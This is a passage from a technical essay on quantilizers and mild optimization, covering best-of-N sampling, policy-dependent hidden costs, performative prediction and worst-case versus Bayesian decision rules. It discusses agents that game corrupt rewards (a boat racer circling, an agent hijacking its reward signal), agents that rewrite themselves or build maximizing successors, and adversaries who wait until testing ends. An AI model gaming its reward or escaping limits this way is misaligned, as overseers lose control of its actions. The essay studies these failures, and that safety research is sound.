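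If the threshold is 1 − q, at least a fraction q of situations pass it. In the worst case every corrupt situation passes too and is really worth nothing, so the agent lands in one with probability at most e/q. Its average true reward is therefore at least

$$(1-q)\left(1-\frac{e}{q}\right).$$

The first factor rewards selection and the second punishes it. The product is largest at q = √e. With e = 0.001, the guarantees are:

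| q | Threshold | Greatest chance of a corrupt situation | Guaranteed true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2% | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1% | 0.89 |
| 0.032 | 0.968 | 3.2% | 0.94 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 10% | 0.89 |
| 0.002 | 0.998 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 100% | 0 |

Selecting from the top 3% gives the best guarantee. The bound on corruption becomes vacuous only at a much smaller fraction, but selecting from less than the top 3% adds very little observed reward because the top 3% already achieves nearly all of the available reward.

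Real tasks may require giving up more reward. In the boat race described earlier, driving in circles scored only about 20% more than winning, so Everitt and colleagues expect that a quantilizer could give up about a fifth of its observed reward and choose from a large range of winning routes. An agent that can hijack its own reward signal might have to give up much more. Unlike a fixed fraction q, a threshold on scores also doesn't cap the density ratio, so if only one situation in a million passes the threshold, an agent that picks among those has a ratio of a million.

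The paper also describes an agent for tasks where it can't stay in one place. This agent picks at random among high-scoring policies that get their rewards from separate sets of situations. Otherwise, the policies might all get their reward from the same corrupt situation by different routes. The guarantee is often weak, because an agent that spends most of its time travelling gets little reward from any one place. The agent would also have to evaluate every policy first, so the design is purely theoretical.

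Everitt and colleagues tested the simpler agent on a grid of 25 squares. One corrupt square had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. One, two or four goal squares had a true reward of 0.9, and the rest had 0.1. The table gives the average true reward over 100 runs for Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, and for quantilizers at three thresholds. The last column gives the expected result of choosing with equal probability among the goals and the corrupt square, the only squares that pass any of the three thresholds.

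| Goal squares | Q-learning | Threshold 0.2 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.8 | Even choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.72 |

Q-learning settled on the corrupt square. The quantilizers did much better when there were several goals, about as well as a uniformly random choice would. With a single goal, the two stricter quantilizers mostly ended up on the corrupt square, far more often than a uniformly random choice would, so the programs can't have matched the agent in the theorem. Individual runs also varied enormously, because an agent that picks one square and stays there is either right or wrong for the rest of the run.

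### Best-of-N sampling

Best-of-N sampling is the closest thing to a quantilizer in everyday use. A language model writes N answers to a question, a reward model scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. The system can return an answer only if it is among the N draws, which happens with probability at most N times the answer's base probability. The density ratio is therefore at most N, and the expected hidden cost is at most N times that of a single draw, the same limit as for a quantilizer with q = 1/N.

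For the same limit, though, best-of-N gets lower scores. With the four actions and N = 10, all ten draws are A about 35% of the time, and the agent then has to return A, which a quantilizer with q = 0.1 never does. Best-of-N has an average proxy utility of 3.91, compared with 5.32 for the quantilizer, even though its largest density ratio is almost the same, at 9.96. With k = 0.1, no choice of N guarantees more than about 3.15, while the quantilizer guarantees 4.32.

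In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) analyse best-of-N under the slightly different assumption that the reward model's average *squared* error under the base policy is at most ε². Since the density ratio is at most N, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that the average error on best-of-N's answers is at most √N·ε. This bound grows more slowly with N than Taylor's, but it also eventually stops constraining the error. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.01, it reaches 1, the largest possible error, at N = 10,000.

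How well any method can do depends on *coverage*, which measures how much of a good policy's behaviour the base policy already produces. Huang and colleagues define it as the good policy's density ratio, averaged over its own answers. For example, if 1% of the base policy's answers are correct, a policy that draws evenly from those has a coverage number C of 100. A larger number means worse coverage. They prove that no method can guarantee to come closer to the good policy than about √C·ε, however many answers it draws. For best-of-N, leaving out constants and logarithms, the shortfall is at most

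$$\frac{C}{N} + \sqrt{N}\,\varepsilon.$$

More draws make it more likely that a good answer is among them, which shrinks the first term, but they also make it more likely that a reward model error leads to a bad answer being chosen. The best N balances these two effects. In the worst problems, even that N leaves a shortfall of about ε^(2/3), while a better method could reduce it to about ε. With ε = 0.001, these shortfalls are about 0.01 and 0.001. If the good policy's density ratio has a low maximum as well as a low average, best-of-N with the right N comes close to the best possible result.

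Huang and colleagues propose an alternative that separates the number of draws from the strength of selection. It samples from the policy that a chi-squared penalty would produce. The system first draws N answers and sets a cut-off so that the average excess of their scores over it equals a set amount, counting the excess as zero for scores below the cut-off. The same equation determines the cut-off in Taylor's theorem, with the strength of the penalty in place of k. The system then draws fresh answers and accepts each with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the cut-off. It therefore favours higher-scoring answers, whereas a quantilizer treats all answers above the cut-off alike. For the four actions with a penalty strength of 0.1, D gets a density ratio of 57 instead of 10. That would be a poor response to Taylor's opponent, who can assign an enormous cost to one rare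 action, but a limit on squared error makes such costs much harder to assign.

Drawing more answers only brings the system closer to the same target policy, so the guarantee doesn't weaken as N grows. The developer still has to set the penalty from C and ε to get the best guarantee, and these are usually unknown. Best-of-N can't reach that guarantee in general, even when the developer knows both.

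Huang and colleagues compared the two methods at N = 8,192 on school mathematics, competition mathematics and chemistry questions. With the weakest reward model, best-of-N made the language model Phi-3-Mini about 5.6% less accurate on school mathematics than a single draw, while the pessimistic method made it 0.9% more accurate, a gain within the margin of error. The pessimistic method had the higher average in eight of twelve comparisons, but many of the differences were not statistically significant. The researchers also chose the best penalty strength for their own method but did not tune N for best-of-N. They suspect that the gap was small because answers were either right or wrong. A policy that draws evenly from the correct answers has the same density ratio for all of them, and best-of-N should already do well in that case.

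### Limiting impact in one area

Taylor proposed *targeted impact* as a way around the trade-off between usefulness and safety. According to MIRI, the designer requires the quantilizer to have low impact only within a specified, restricted domain. The agent might then get much of the benefit of maximizing without a proportional increase in cost.

Jermyn couldn't see how this would work. Taylor's condition for targeted impact looked identical to the one for ordinary quantilization, so it seemed to lead to the same agent with the same trade-off. Jermyn asked readers for an explanation and still didn't have one when replying to their comments.

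If the designer knows which part of an action can do harm, the agent can select more strongly on the rest without weakening the bound. Suppose an agent chooses both a molecule to simulate and a way of using the laboratory's computers, and only the use of the computers can have a hidden cost. The expected cost then depends only on that use. If the agent keeps the density ratio for that part of the action below 1/q, the 1/q bound holds however hard it searches for the best molecule. An ordinary quantilizer would instead limit both parts together. The modified agent is safe only if the choice of molecule is harmless, which is doubtful once someone makes the molecule and gives it to patients.

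## Costs that respond to the policy

Taylor's opponent chooses the hidden costs after seeing the agent's policy p. The 1/q bound still holds, because the opponent must keep the average cost under γ within k. But the bound can fail if adopting p itself raises that average. A *policy-dependent cost* is a hidden cost that changes depending on which policy the agent follows. It can make a careful measurement of k wrong even though γ stays the same.

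### Which moves the theorem allows

In the heap of 1,000 apples, the one rotten apple has a hidden cost of 500, so k is 0.5 and a shopper who draws from the heaviest hundred has an expected cost of at most 5. Suppose the grocer decides which apple will be rotten only after watching how the shopper chooses. The grocer picks one of the heaviest hundred, and the expected cost is 5, equal to the theorem's bound.

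Now suppose the grocer notices that this shopper likes heavy apples, and swaps in waterlogged ones until fifty of the heaviest hundred are rotten. The average cost of a blind draw rises from 0.5 to 25, and the average cost of the shopper's draw is still ten times as high, at 250.

Write c(a; p) for the hidden cost of action a when the agent follows p. Once p is settled, this is an ordinary nonnegative function of a, so

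$$\mathbb{E}_p[c(a;p)] \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_\gamma[c(a;p)].$$

But a designer who tested γ before building the agent measured E_γ[c(a; γ)], the average cost when everyone else responds to γ. The theorem does not connect the two averages. The KL and chi-squared bounds have the same gap, since their limits also describe hidden costs under γ.

### A trap for predictable agents

Suppose γ chooses evenly among 1,000 actions, with proxy utilities from 1 to 1,000. A rival sets a trap with a cost of 1,000 on any action that the agent uses at least 5% of the time. In a market, the rival might be a firm that learns a large trader's habits and buys just ahead of it. γ uses each action 0.1% of the time, so the rival sets no traps. The designer correctly measures k = 0 and calculates a bound on expected cost of 0/q = 0.

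A quantilizer with q = 0.01 takes each of the top ten actions 10% of the time. The rival traps all ten, so the agent loses 1,000 every time it acts. The designer's value for k was wrong, but the inequality still holds, because the traps raise the average cost under γ to 10, and 10/0.01 is 1,000.

The loss also drops abruptly at a threshold value of q. With q = 0.02, the agent uses each of 20 actions exactly 5% of the time and still loses 1,000. With q = 0.021, it uses each of 21 actions about 4.8% of the time and loses nothing. No amount of testing γ would reveal this threshold. Taylor's formula makes the problem worse, because with k = 0 it recommends the maximizer.

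### Rivals who react to the score

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) uses the term *adversarial Goodhart* for cases where an agent with different goals breaks the link between a proxy and what it stands for. In the paper's simplest model, a regulator selects options by a metric equal to the true goal plus an error X. Another agent sees the regulator's choice of metric, then favours options where its own goal multiplied by X is high. This product is uncorrelated with the agent's goal over the full set of options, but positively correlated with it among the options the regulator selects, because those tend to have a high X. The regulator's selection therefore serves the other agent.

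Incentives can do the same. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the (possibly legendary) story of British authorities in colonial India who offered a reward for dead cobras, which led some people to breed cobras and kill them for the reward. An estimate of k based on how people behaved before the reward would have missed this, because hardly anyone would have been breeding cobras then.

Tests may miss such reactions too. *Embedded Agency* points out that adversaries have a reason to wait until testing is over. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured how a more trusted score changes as a system optimizes a learned score. It leaves out adversarial Goodhart because its models were too weak to manipulate the learned score, and it advises caution in extrapolating its curves to models that can.

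Costs can respond to a policy even when no other agent is hostile. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) lists accidental steering and coordination failures, as well as deliberate attacks, among the ways that several optimizing systems can fail when they interact.

### Many copies of one policy

A wind-speed model may be accurate for one windmill and wrong for a hundred, because the windmills slow the wind. Manheim and Garrabrant use this example to show that a regulator's action can break a relationship the regulator had understood correctly.

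Copies of an AI system can have the same effect. Suppose 1,000 funds run the same trading agent, and the market crashes if at least 300 of them sell a certain share in the same minute. Human traders would each sell it in 1% of minutes, independently of one another, so about ten in 1,000 would sell in any given minute and a crash would practically never happen. If selling has the highest proxy utility, a quantilizer with q = 0.02 sells in 50% of minutes, so about 500 copies sell at once and the market crashes. A trial of one copy among 999 human traders would have shown no cost.

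The designer can make the cost fixed again by treating the 1,000 choices as one joint action. But the density ratio for that joint action can be as high as 50^1000, and the same compounding weakens the guarantee over many steps.

Randomizing spreads the risk only if the copies draw independently. If they all use the same random numbers and see the same data, even copies that imitate γ exactly will sell together in 1% of minutes. The market then crashes about once every hundred minutes, even though each copy has a density ratio of 1, the safest possible value. The human traders' record comes from people who decided separately, and matching one person's probabilities doesn't make the copies' decisions independent.

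*Embedded Agency* raises the question of whether two robots that run the same code and have had the same experiences should each act as if its decision determines what both do. The designer can see the problem with k without answering this, because the designer chooses p for every copy. The relevant cost is therefore the cost when all of them follow it.

### Handing the job to another agent

An agent can also change which policy runs later, by rewriting itself or building a successor. *Embedded Agency* warns that the successor need not be a quantilizer, but MIRI had already pointed out that delegating to a maximizer may be very rare under γ. If γ delegates with probability one in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 delegates with probability at most 1 in 10,000.

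That protection helps, but it is limited because people often delegate. Suppose human traders run optimization software in 5% of their sessions. At q = 0.01, the cap on the density ratio then lets the agent run it in every session. The software may also be more dangerous when the agent runs it. People usually check the results and discard strange ones, so the costs observed in human trading reflect that check. If the agent skips it, the same action has a higher cost.

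Whether the agent would have an incentive to rewrite itself is a separate question. In the four-action example, the quantilizer with q = 0.1 has an average proxy utility of 5.32. If it judged its own design by g, it could raise this to 10 by becoming a maximizer. *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization*, a post on worst-case agents, presents this as the standard objection to any design that randomizes, because under ordinary expected utility a mixture of options is best only if every option in it is best.

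The post addresses this by building the worst case into the agent's goal. With k = 0.1, mixing B, C and D guarantees 4.32, while no single action guarantees more than 3.89, so an agent that cares about the guarantee has a reason to keep randomizing. The post proves that in any given environment, switching to a different goal partway through never gives such an agent a better result by its original standard. However, the agent has to update its set of possible utility functions as it goes, and the update depends on what it would have done in situations that never arose.

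One reader of the post objected that this assumes the proxy's error is small on average under γ, and that most of the difficulty is in justifying that assumption. If γ comes from a simple prior over policies, it may not separate policies that build optimizers from the rest, and the ones that build optimizers could then fill most of the top of the ranking. The reader argued that, given the assumption, even an ordinary quantilizer that picks one policy at the start is stable, because any policy that builds a harmful successor must be very rare under γ. I think that is right for fixed costs, but k then has to include everything a successor might do.

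An agent can also rewrite itself badly by mistake. The option to self-modify does no harm to a perfectly rational agent, but *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) shows that it can harm an agent whose rationality is limited.

### Limiting the response

Machine learning researchers have studied a similar problem in prediction. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that estimates a high risk of default, charges the customer a high interest rate, and so makes default more likely. The data therefore depend on the model the bank deploys. The proofs in the paper rely on the assumption that a change in the model's parameters shifts the distribution of the data by at most ε times the size of the change. According to the survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025), this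 smoothness assumption takes the place of a model of what the other people involved want.

The same kind of assumption can repair the 1/q bound. Suppose the average hidden cost under γ rises by at most ε times the share of probability that the agent moves away from γ. A quantilizer whose cut-off splits no action moves a share of 1 − q, so

$$\mathbb{E}_p[c(a;p)] \;\le\; \frac{k+\varepsilon(1-q)}{q}.$$

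In the four-action example with k = 0.1 and q = 0.1, a response of ε = 0.1 raises the worst expected loss from 1 to 1.9. Once ε exceeds 0.332, this quantilizer guarantees less than imitation does. (The formula is the one for hidden benefits of up to b, with ε in place of b.)

The rival with the traps responds much more sharply. Raising one action's probability from 0.1% to 5% moves only 4.9% of the probability but adds 1 to the average cost under γ, so ε must be at least 20.4. At q = 0.01, the bound is then about 2,020, which is true but useless because no trap costs more than 1,000.

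A designer who knows the rival's rule can do better, because at most 20 actions can each have a probability of 5% or more. The average cost under γ therefore never exceeds 20, whatever the agent does. With k = 20, Taylor's formula gives q = 0.2, which guarantees at least 800.5. This quantilizer actually gets 900.5 because it triggers no traps.

Either repair requires knowing how others will respond. Tests of γ can't show this, because ε describes what happens when the agent stops behaving like γ.

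### Measuring the budget again

A designer could instead deploy the agent, measure the average cost of γ's actions while the rival responds to p, and choose a new q. Here is what happens if the designer keeps doing this with the traps, starting from q = 0.01 and using Taylor's formula each time:

| Deployment | q | Actions used | Average proxy utility | Expected hidden cost | k measured afterwards |
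|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 10 | 995.5 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.141 | 141 | 930 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.045 | 45 | 978 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.001 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |

From the third deployment on, the agent alternates between a maximizer that loses everything and a quantilizer that loses nothing. After each safe deployment, the designer concludes that caution is unnecessary. No value of q is the best choice for the k it produces. A designer who used the highest recent k instead of the latest one could stop at q = 0.045, but only after losing 1,000 at least twice. If the loss were a market crash, the designer might not get a second measurement.

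Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges if the loss function is smooth and curves upwards strongly enough, and the response to the policy is weak enough. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) states the last condition exactly: the strength of the response, ε, must be smaller than the curvature constant divided by the smoothness constant. If any of these assumptions fails, retraining may never converge. A rival who reacts at a sharp threshold violates the condition on the response.

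Even when retraining converges, the resulting model may not be the one with the lowest loss. Perdomo and colleagues distinguish a *stable* model, which is the best one for the data that results from using it, from an *optimal* model, which has the lowest loss when each model is judged on the data that results from its own use. In their example, the forecast affects the outcome. With one choice of numbers, the probability of an event is 70% plus a quarter of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. The stable forecast is 76.7%, which is also the true probability. A forecast of 90% makes the true probability 80%, but it has a lower average squared error, 0.170 against 0.179, because it makes the outcome easier to predict.

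The gap can be much larger. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives one case where methods for finding stable points converge to the worst available model, and another where stable points can be arbitrarily far from the best. So if k stays the same from one measurement to the next, it is accurate, but the designer may still have chosen a bad policy.

Researchers studying agents have mostly accepted this limitation. In *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022) study agents whose policy changes both the rewards and how the environment moves from one situation to the next. They prove that repeated training with a regularization term, which discourages extreme solutions, reaches a stable policy under certain assumptions about the environment. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the extensions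 of this work also sought stable policies that are not optimal, and tries to find optimal ones.

### Opponents that remember

Trying a policy and changing it later works only if the effects of earlier actions wear off. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, study a player who repeatedly picks an action and suffers a loss between 0 and 1. An *oblivious* adversary sets each round's losses without regard to the player's earlier actions, while an *adaptive* adversary can make them depend on all of those actions.

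The usual measure of performance, regret, compares the player's total loss with that of the best fixed action. This comparison makes little sense against an adaptive adversary, because the fixed action's loss is calculated as if the adversary were still responding to the player's real actions. A designer who measures k under γ and then runs p makes a similar mistake by combining p's actions with the world's response to γ.

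Arora and colleagues propose *policy regret*, which compares the player's loss with the loss the player would have had by taking one fixed action in every round. They prove that no player can keep policy regret low against every adaptive adversary. In the proof, the adversary picks an action that the player might take first. If the player does so, every later round has a loss of 1, and otherwise every round has a loss of 0. With ten actions, at least one has a 10% or greater chance of being taken first, so the expected loss over a million rounds can be about 100,000. Ordinary regret is zero here because every action is equally bad after the first round.

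The result improves if the adversary remembers only a limited number of recent actions. The player can then repeat each action for a block of rounds and learn from the average cost over the block, most of which reflects the adversary's response to that action alone. For a fixed list of actions, policy regret grows as the number of rounds to the power 2/3. Over a million rounds, this is about 10,000, ignoring constants.

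So a designer facing the trap-setting rival can learn from trial deployments if the rival removes its traps soon after a habit ends. An irreversible loss is like the adversary in the impossibility proof, because in both cases one early action determines every later round.

### Trusting whole policies

Taylor's theorem applies unchanged if the designer treats each whole policy as a single action. The base distribution is then over policies, and the cost of a policy includes everyone's response to it. If policies drawn from this distribution have an average hidden cost of k, a quantilizer that draws from the top fraction q of them has an expected hidden cost of at most k/q.

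The evidence has to be about policies too. Pooled records of 1,000 actions don't show whether each trader varied their actions or stuck to a few. If the designer looks at traders one by one and finds that 1% have habits narrow enough to lose 1,000 every time, k is 10, and the designer can see the danger before anyone builds the agent. But each trader now counts as one observation, however many trades they made, so a test that required 3,000 harmless actions now requires 3,000 harmless deployments. Past deployments by single traders are also weak evidence about a policy that thousands of copies will run at once.

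A designer with a reliable forecast of the response doesn't need a base distribution. Against the traps, the best policy gives each of the top 20 actions a probability just under 5% and the next action the remainder, for a true value of about 990. *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation* (2026) explains that such a policy is hard to find because the designer has to anticipate the response to every candidate. The paper combines ambiguity sets with data that respond to decisions, and looks for stable points rather than the best policy. Some methods estimate the response from past deployments, and *Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems* (2026) warns that ignoring the response can favour changes that look good on current data and do harm after deployment.

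A slightly wrong forecast can lead to almost as much hidden cost as no forecast. If the designer believes the rival's threshold is 6% when it is 5%, the policy that looks best gives each of the top 16 actions a probability just under 6%. The rival traps all 16, and the expected hidden cost is about 960.

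## Worst case or expected case

For the theorem in *Another view of quantilizers*, Taylor assumed an opponent who chooses the hidden costs, in order to find a policy with a guarantee. But most hidden costs don't come from an adversary. For example, nobody tailors the damage from a market crash to the trading agent's policy. A designer could instead assign probabilities to hidden costs, as an insurer does, and build the agent with the best average result.

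### Why one action is enough

Suppose the designer has a probability distribution over hidden costs, and write c̄(a) for the expected hidden cost of action a. If the costs don't depend on the agent's policy, the expected true value of a policy p is

$$\sum_a p(a)\,\big[g(a) - \bar c(a)\big].$$

A randomized policy's value is a weighted average of g(a) − c̄(a) over the actions it might take, and an average can't exceed its largest item. Always taking the action with the highest g(a) − c̄(a) is therefore at least as good as any randomized policy.

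In the four-action example, suppose the designer thinks that D may have a hidden cost of 100 and that the other actions have none. If the probability of that cost exceeds 4.7%, the quantilizer with q = 0.1 does better on average than the maximizer. But always taking C, which is worth 8, beats both, so the designer's doubts about D are a reason to avoid D rather than to randomize.

Randomizing can still help if the costs respond to the policy, as they did with the rival who set traps for predictable agents. Demski argues similarly in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* that when an adversary can exploit a proxy, the problem belongs to game theory, where randomized strategies are often useful. Randomizing can also help if the designer sets a separate limit on harm. Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, thought such limits might be desirable when one kind of error kills people and another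 only loses money. For example, suppose an agent must choose between B, which never causes a crash, and D, which causes one 1% of the time. If the designer allows a 0.1% chance of a crash, the agent does best by taking D 10% of the time.

### The belief that fits a quantilizer

Now reverse the order of play, so that the opponent commits to a cost function and the agent then takes the best action against it. To hold the agent to a true value of t, the opponent must charge every action that scores above t for the whole excess. Charging more would waste budget. The opponent's best choice, the *equilibrium cost*, is therefore

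$$c(a) = \max\big(0,\; g(a) - t\big), \qquad\text{with } t \text{ set so that } \mathbb{E}_\gamma[c(a)] = k.$$

The same equation determined the quantilizer's cut-off score, so t equals the quantilizer's guaranteed value. With k = 0.1, t is 4.32, because 0.09 × 0.68 + 0.009 × 3.68 + 0.001 × 5.68 = 0.1. This gives a second proof of Taylor's result, because no policy can get more than 4.32 against this cost, and the quantilizer gets at least 4.32 against every cost in the set.

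A designer could believe that a single action carries the whole hidden cost, and know only the odds that each action is the one. The average costs would be the same under this belief.

| Action | Proxy utility | Equilibrium cost | True value | Chance it carries the whole cost | Its cost if so |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0% | n/a |
| B | 5 | 0.68 | 4.32 | 61.2% | 1.11 |
| C | 8 | 3.68 | 4.32 | 33.1% | 11.1 |
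| D | 10 | 5.68 | 4.32 | 5.7% | 100 |

With this belief, the quantilizer's expected loss is 1 whichever action carries the cost, so its value is always 4.32. The maximizer has a 94.3% chance of a true value of 10 and a 5.7% chance of −90, which also averages 4.32. A designer who goes by expected value is indifferent between them, so this belief alone gives no reason to quantilize. Small changes in the belief also break the tie. If the chance that D carries the cost falls to 5%, D is worth 5 and the maximizer is best. If it rises to 6.5%, D is worth 3.5 and the agent should never take it.

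A *prior* is a probability distribution that someone holds before seeing the evidence. The prior in the table is *least favourable*, meaning that the best policy for it does worse than the best policy for any other prior over the allowed costs. Wald showed that, under weak conditions, a minimax solution is also a best policy for a least favourable prior. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture slides *Minimax Procedures* give the simplest version, in which each side has finitely many options and a least favourable prior and a minimax policy always exist. That version is enough here because the opponent can do no better than choose at random which action gets the whole budget.

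A policy that is best for the least favourable prior need not be minimax. Under Wald's test, a policy is minimax if it is best for some prior and its worst result is no worse than its average under that prior. The quantilizer passes because its worst result and its average are both 4.32. The maximizer has the same average, but it fails because its worst result is −90. The prior rules out only policies that sometimes take A, so the designer still needs the maxmin rule to choose among the rest.

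The KL penalty has the same feature, since its opponent also leaves the agent indifferent. Brekelmans and colleagues trace this result to work by Ortega and Lee, and show that it can fail for other penalties whose best policy drops some actions. A dropped action can remain worth less than the others, as A does in the table.

### When the designer can't trust a prior

Wald thought the minimax rule seemed reasonable when no prior exists or the experimenter doesn't know it, which he considered the usual situation in statistics. It is also common for rare actions. In 3,000 draws from γ, D appears about three times. Suppose each use of D has either a 1% or a 10% chance of a hidden cost of 100, and C has no hidden cost. Three harmless uses are 97% likely in the first case and 73% likely in the second, so they hardly help to tell the two apart, and the choice between C and D depends almost entirely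 on what the designer believed at the start. After three harmless uses, a designer who started with even odds would value D at about 5.1 and take C. One who started out 95% sure of the lower risk would value D at about 8.7 and take it, though D is worth nothing if the risk is really 10%.

Fischer, benjaminko and colleagues (2023), in *AISC team report*, from the research programme AI Safety Camp, considered agents whose beliefs are only approximately right. They agreed that an agent with ideal beliefs should maximize expected utility. But a real agent can only estimate those beliefs, so the expected utility it calculates is a proxy, and maximizing it can bring back Goodhart's law. The agent could have beliefs about the errors in its beliefs, but those would be approximate too. The team still expected Bayesian reasoning to reduce the problem, because it would leave a smaller gap between the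 proxy and what it stands for.

Demski once wrote that Bayesian reasoning defeats at least the simplest form of Goodhart's law, but later withdrew the claim, partly because a weighted average of several slightly wrong utility functions is another slightly wrong utility function. Suppose the agent gives equal weight to three candidate goals, one of which is right. One plan scores 10, 10 and −9 on the three goals, while another scores 3 on each. The agent chooses the first because it has the higher average, even though it is terrible if the third goal is the right one. That is a reasonable gamble if the weights are accurate probabilities, but Demski worries that a strong optimizer will search for plans like the first, and that the right goal may not be among the candidates at all. One reply to Demski's post is that the damage is limited if the candidates include steep losses for leaving out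 anything people need, though this helps only if the designer thinks to include those losses.

Choosing the option with the highest estimated value also tends to select one that someone overestimated, even without an opponent. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that people who choose this way should expect to be disappointed, even when each estimate is unbiased. When the options are really all equally good, the average disappointment is about 0.85 standard deviations of the estimates with three options and about 2 with 30, according to their figures as quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (Muehlhauser, 2011). Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected an error in their other simulations and still found that disappointment shrinks as the true values move further apart.

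But their remedy is Bayesian. They recommend adjusting each estimate according to its reliability, which they call "disciplined skepticism". Suppose the designer of the four-action agent expects actions to be worth about 1, with a variance of 4, and thinks the scores of B, C and D have errors with variances of 1, 4 and 16. If the values and errors are normally distributed, the adjusted estimates are 1 for A, 4.2 for B, 4.5 for C and 2.8 for D. The agent should then take C every time. This is milder than maximizing the raw score and involves no opponent or randomness. Yet against Taylor's opponent, with k = 0.1, always taking C guarantees only −3.1.

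So the optimizer's curse is a good reason to adjust scores. It supports the maxmin rule only if the designer can't trust the adjustment. The adjustment can also be hard to calculate. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post, quotes earlier work that found that fully evaluating decisions that mix averaging with maximizing takes large samples or long computing times.

Some researchers conclude that AI developers need a firm limit on optimization. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that developers can't capture their intentions exactly in an objective, that training won't satisfy the objective exactly, and that nobody can tell in advance where further optimization starts to do harm. Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, likewise suggests that the harm from maximizing a proxy poses problems for applying decision theory. If nobody can tell in advance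 where the harm starts, though, a developer who accepts the need for a limit still doesn't know where to put it, and Taylor's formula gives an answer only if the developer knows k.

### What the worst case ignores

The maxmin rule discards everything the designer knows about hidden costs except the boundary of the ambiguity set, and that can be a great deal. Suppose a huge number of options are all worth zero, and their scores have independent errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A quantilizer with q at one in a million picks options with an average score of about 5, so it overestimates their value by about 5. The average size of an error under γ is 0.8, so Taylor's bound allows an expected loss of 800,000. The bound is correct if an opponent can arrange the errors at will, but it is useless to a designer with good evidence that the errors are random and light-tailed.

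Worst-case reasoning can also lead to excessive caution about the budget. Suppose the designer of the four-action agent is 90% sure that k is 0.01, but thinks there is a 10% chance that it is 0.5. A designer who also applies the maxmin rule to k must plan for 0.5, and so should imitate γ. The guaranteed value of imitation, averaged over the two possible budgets, is 1.37, compared with 4.73 for the quantilizer with q = 0.1. If k is 0.5, however, the quantilizer guarantees only 0.32, and imitation guarantees 0.93. The designer who imitates γ therefore gives up 3.36 on average to gain 0.61 in the unlikely case.

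A more moderate designer could assign probabilities to k but still refuse to guess which actions are costly. This seems sensible, since there may be evidence about the average cost even when there is none about individual rare actions.

The choice of ambiguity set raises the same difficulty as the choice of prior. Changing the set can change the best policy from quantilization to imitation or maximization, so someone has to defend the choice, and ignorance alone doesn't single out one set. But the budget is less demanding than a prior because it requires only one number instead of a probability for every possible pattern of costs.

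*Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* adapts the maxmin problem to unreliable scores. It starts from an agent that maximizes true utility plus error, and treats the search for high errors as if an opponent had chosen them within a known limit. Gillen, who wrote the paper, was dissatisfied with this adversarial framing and wanted alternatives, because under slightly different assumptions it seemed intuitively fine to just take the action at the 99th percentile. A designer who knows how true values and errors are distributed can calculate the best percentile and always take that action. Gillen added that the best percentile can be very sensitive to small mistakes about those distributions.

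A designer can also combine the two approaches by first adjusting the scores for expected errors, then treating the adjusted scores as a new proxy utility with its own budget for whatever the adjustment missed. With the adjusted estimates above and a remaining budget of 0.1, the best policy draws from B and C in proportion to their base probabilities and guarantees 3.22. It never chooses D, which had the highest unadjusted score, because D's adjusted score is too low. As the designer's beliefs improve, the remaining budget shrinks and the agent can safely optimize harder. Demski finds this property of quantilization appealing, and doubts that explicit uncertainty about the goal could ever justify unlimited optimization.

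### Mildness without an opponent

Fischer and colleagues looked for cases where ordinary expected value already favours a moderate score. In their setting, an action's score is its true value plus an independent error, and the agent knows both distributions. In one family of examples, the expected true value kept rising with the score unless the error's tail was both heavier than the true value's and at least as heavy as an exponential's. When the expected true value keeps rising, an ideal Bayesian agent picks the highest-scoring action and has no reason to be mild.

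The result changes when some scores are much less reliable than others and the agent can't tell which. In one example in the *AISC team report*, each error has its own randomly chosen spread. The expected true value is then highest for actions with modest scores and falls back towards the average at very high scores. In another, errors come from several sources with different averages, and the expected true value rises and falls several times as the score increases.

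In a simpler version, true values follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The error in an option's score has a standard deviation of 1 for 90% of options and 10 for the other 10%. An option that scores 3.3 has an expected true value of 1.35. For an option that scores 6, the expected true value is only 0.09, because a score that high almost certainly comes from the unreliable group. It stays below 0.3 for scores from 6 to 30. Among options scoring up to 30, the best choice is the one whose score is closest to 3.3, and the agent should take it every time.

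This example also shows the sensitivity that worried Gillen. A designer who thinks only 1% of options are unreliable will aim for a score of about 4.3 and expect a true value of 1.90, but will get 0.90 on average. A designer who thinks every score is reliable will take the highest one available. If that score is 20, the designer will expect a true value of 10 but get about 0.2.

The AI Safety Camp team left testing mild optimization under mistaken beliefs to future work. Their examples support choosing moderate scores in some circumstances, but the team didn't derive quantilization or show that it handles mistaken beliefs better than plain maximization.

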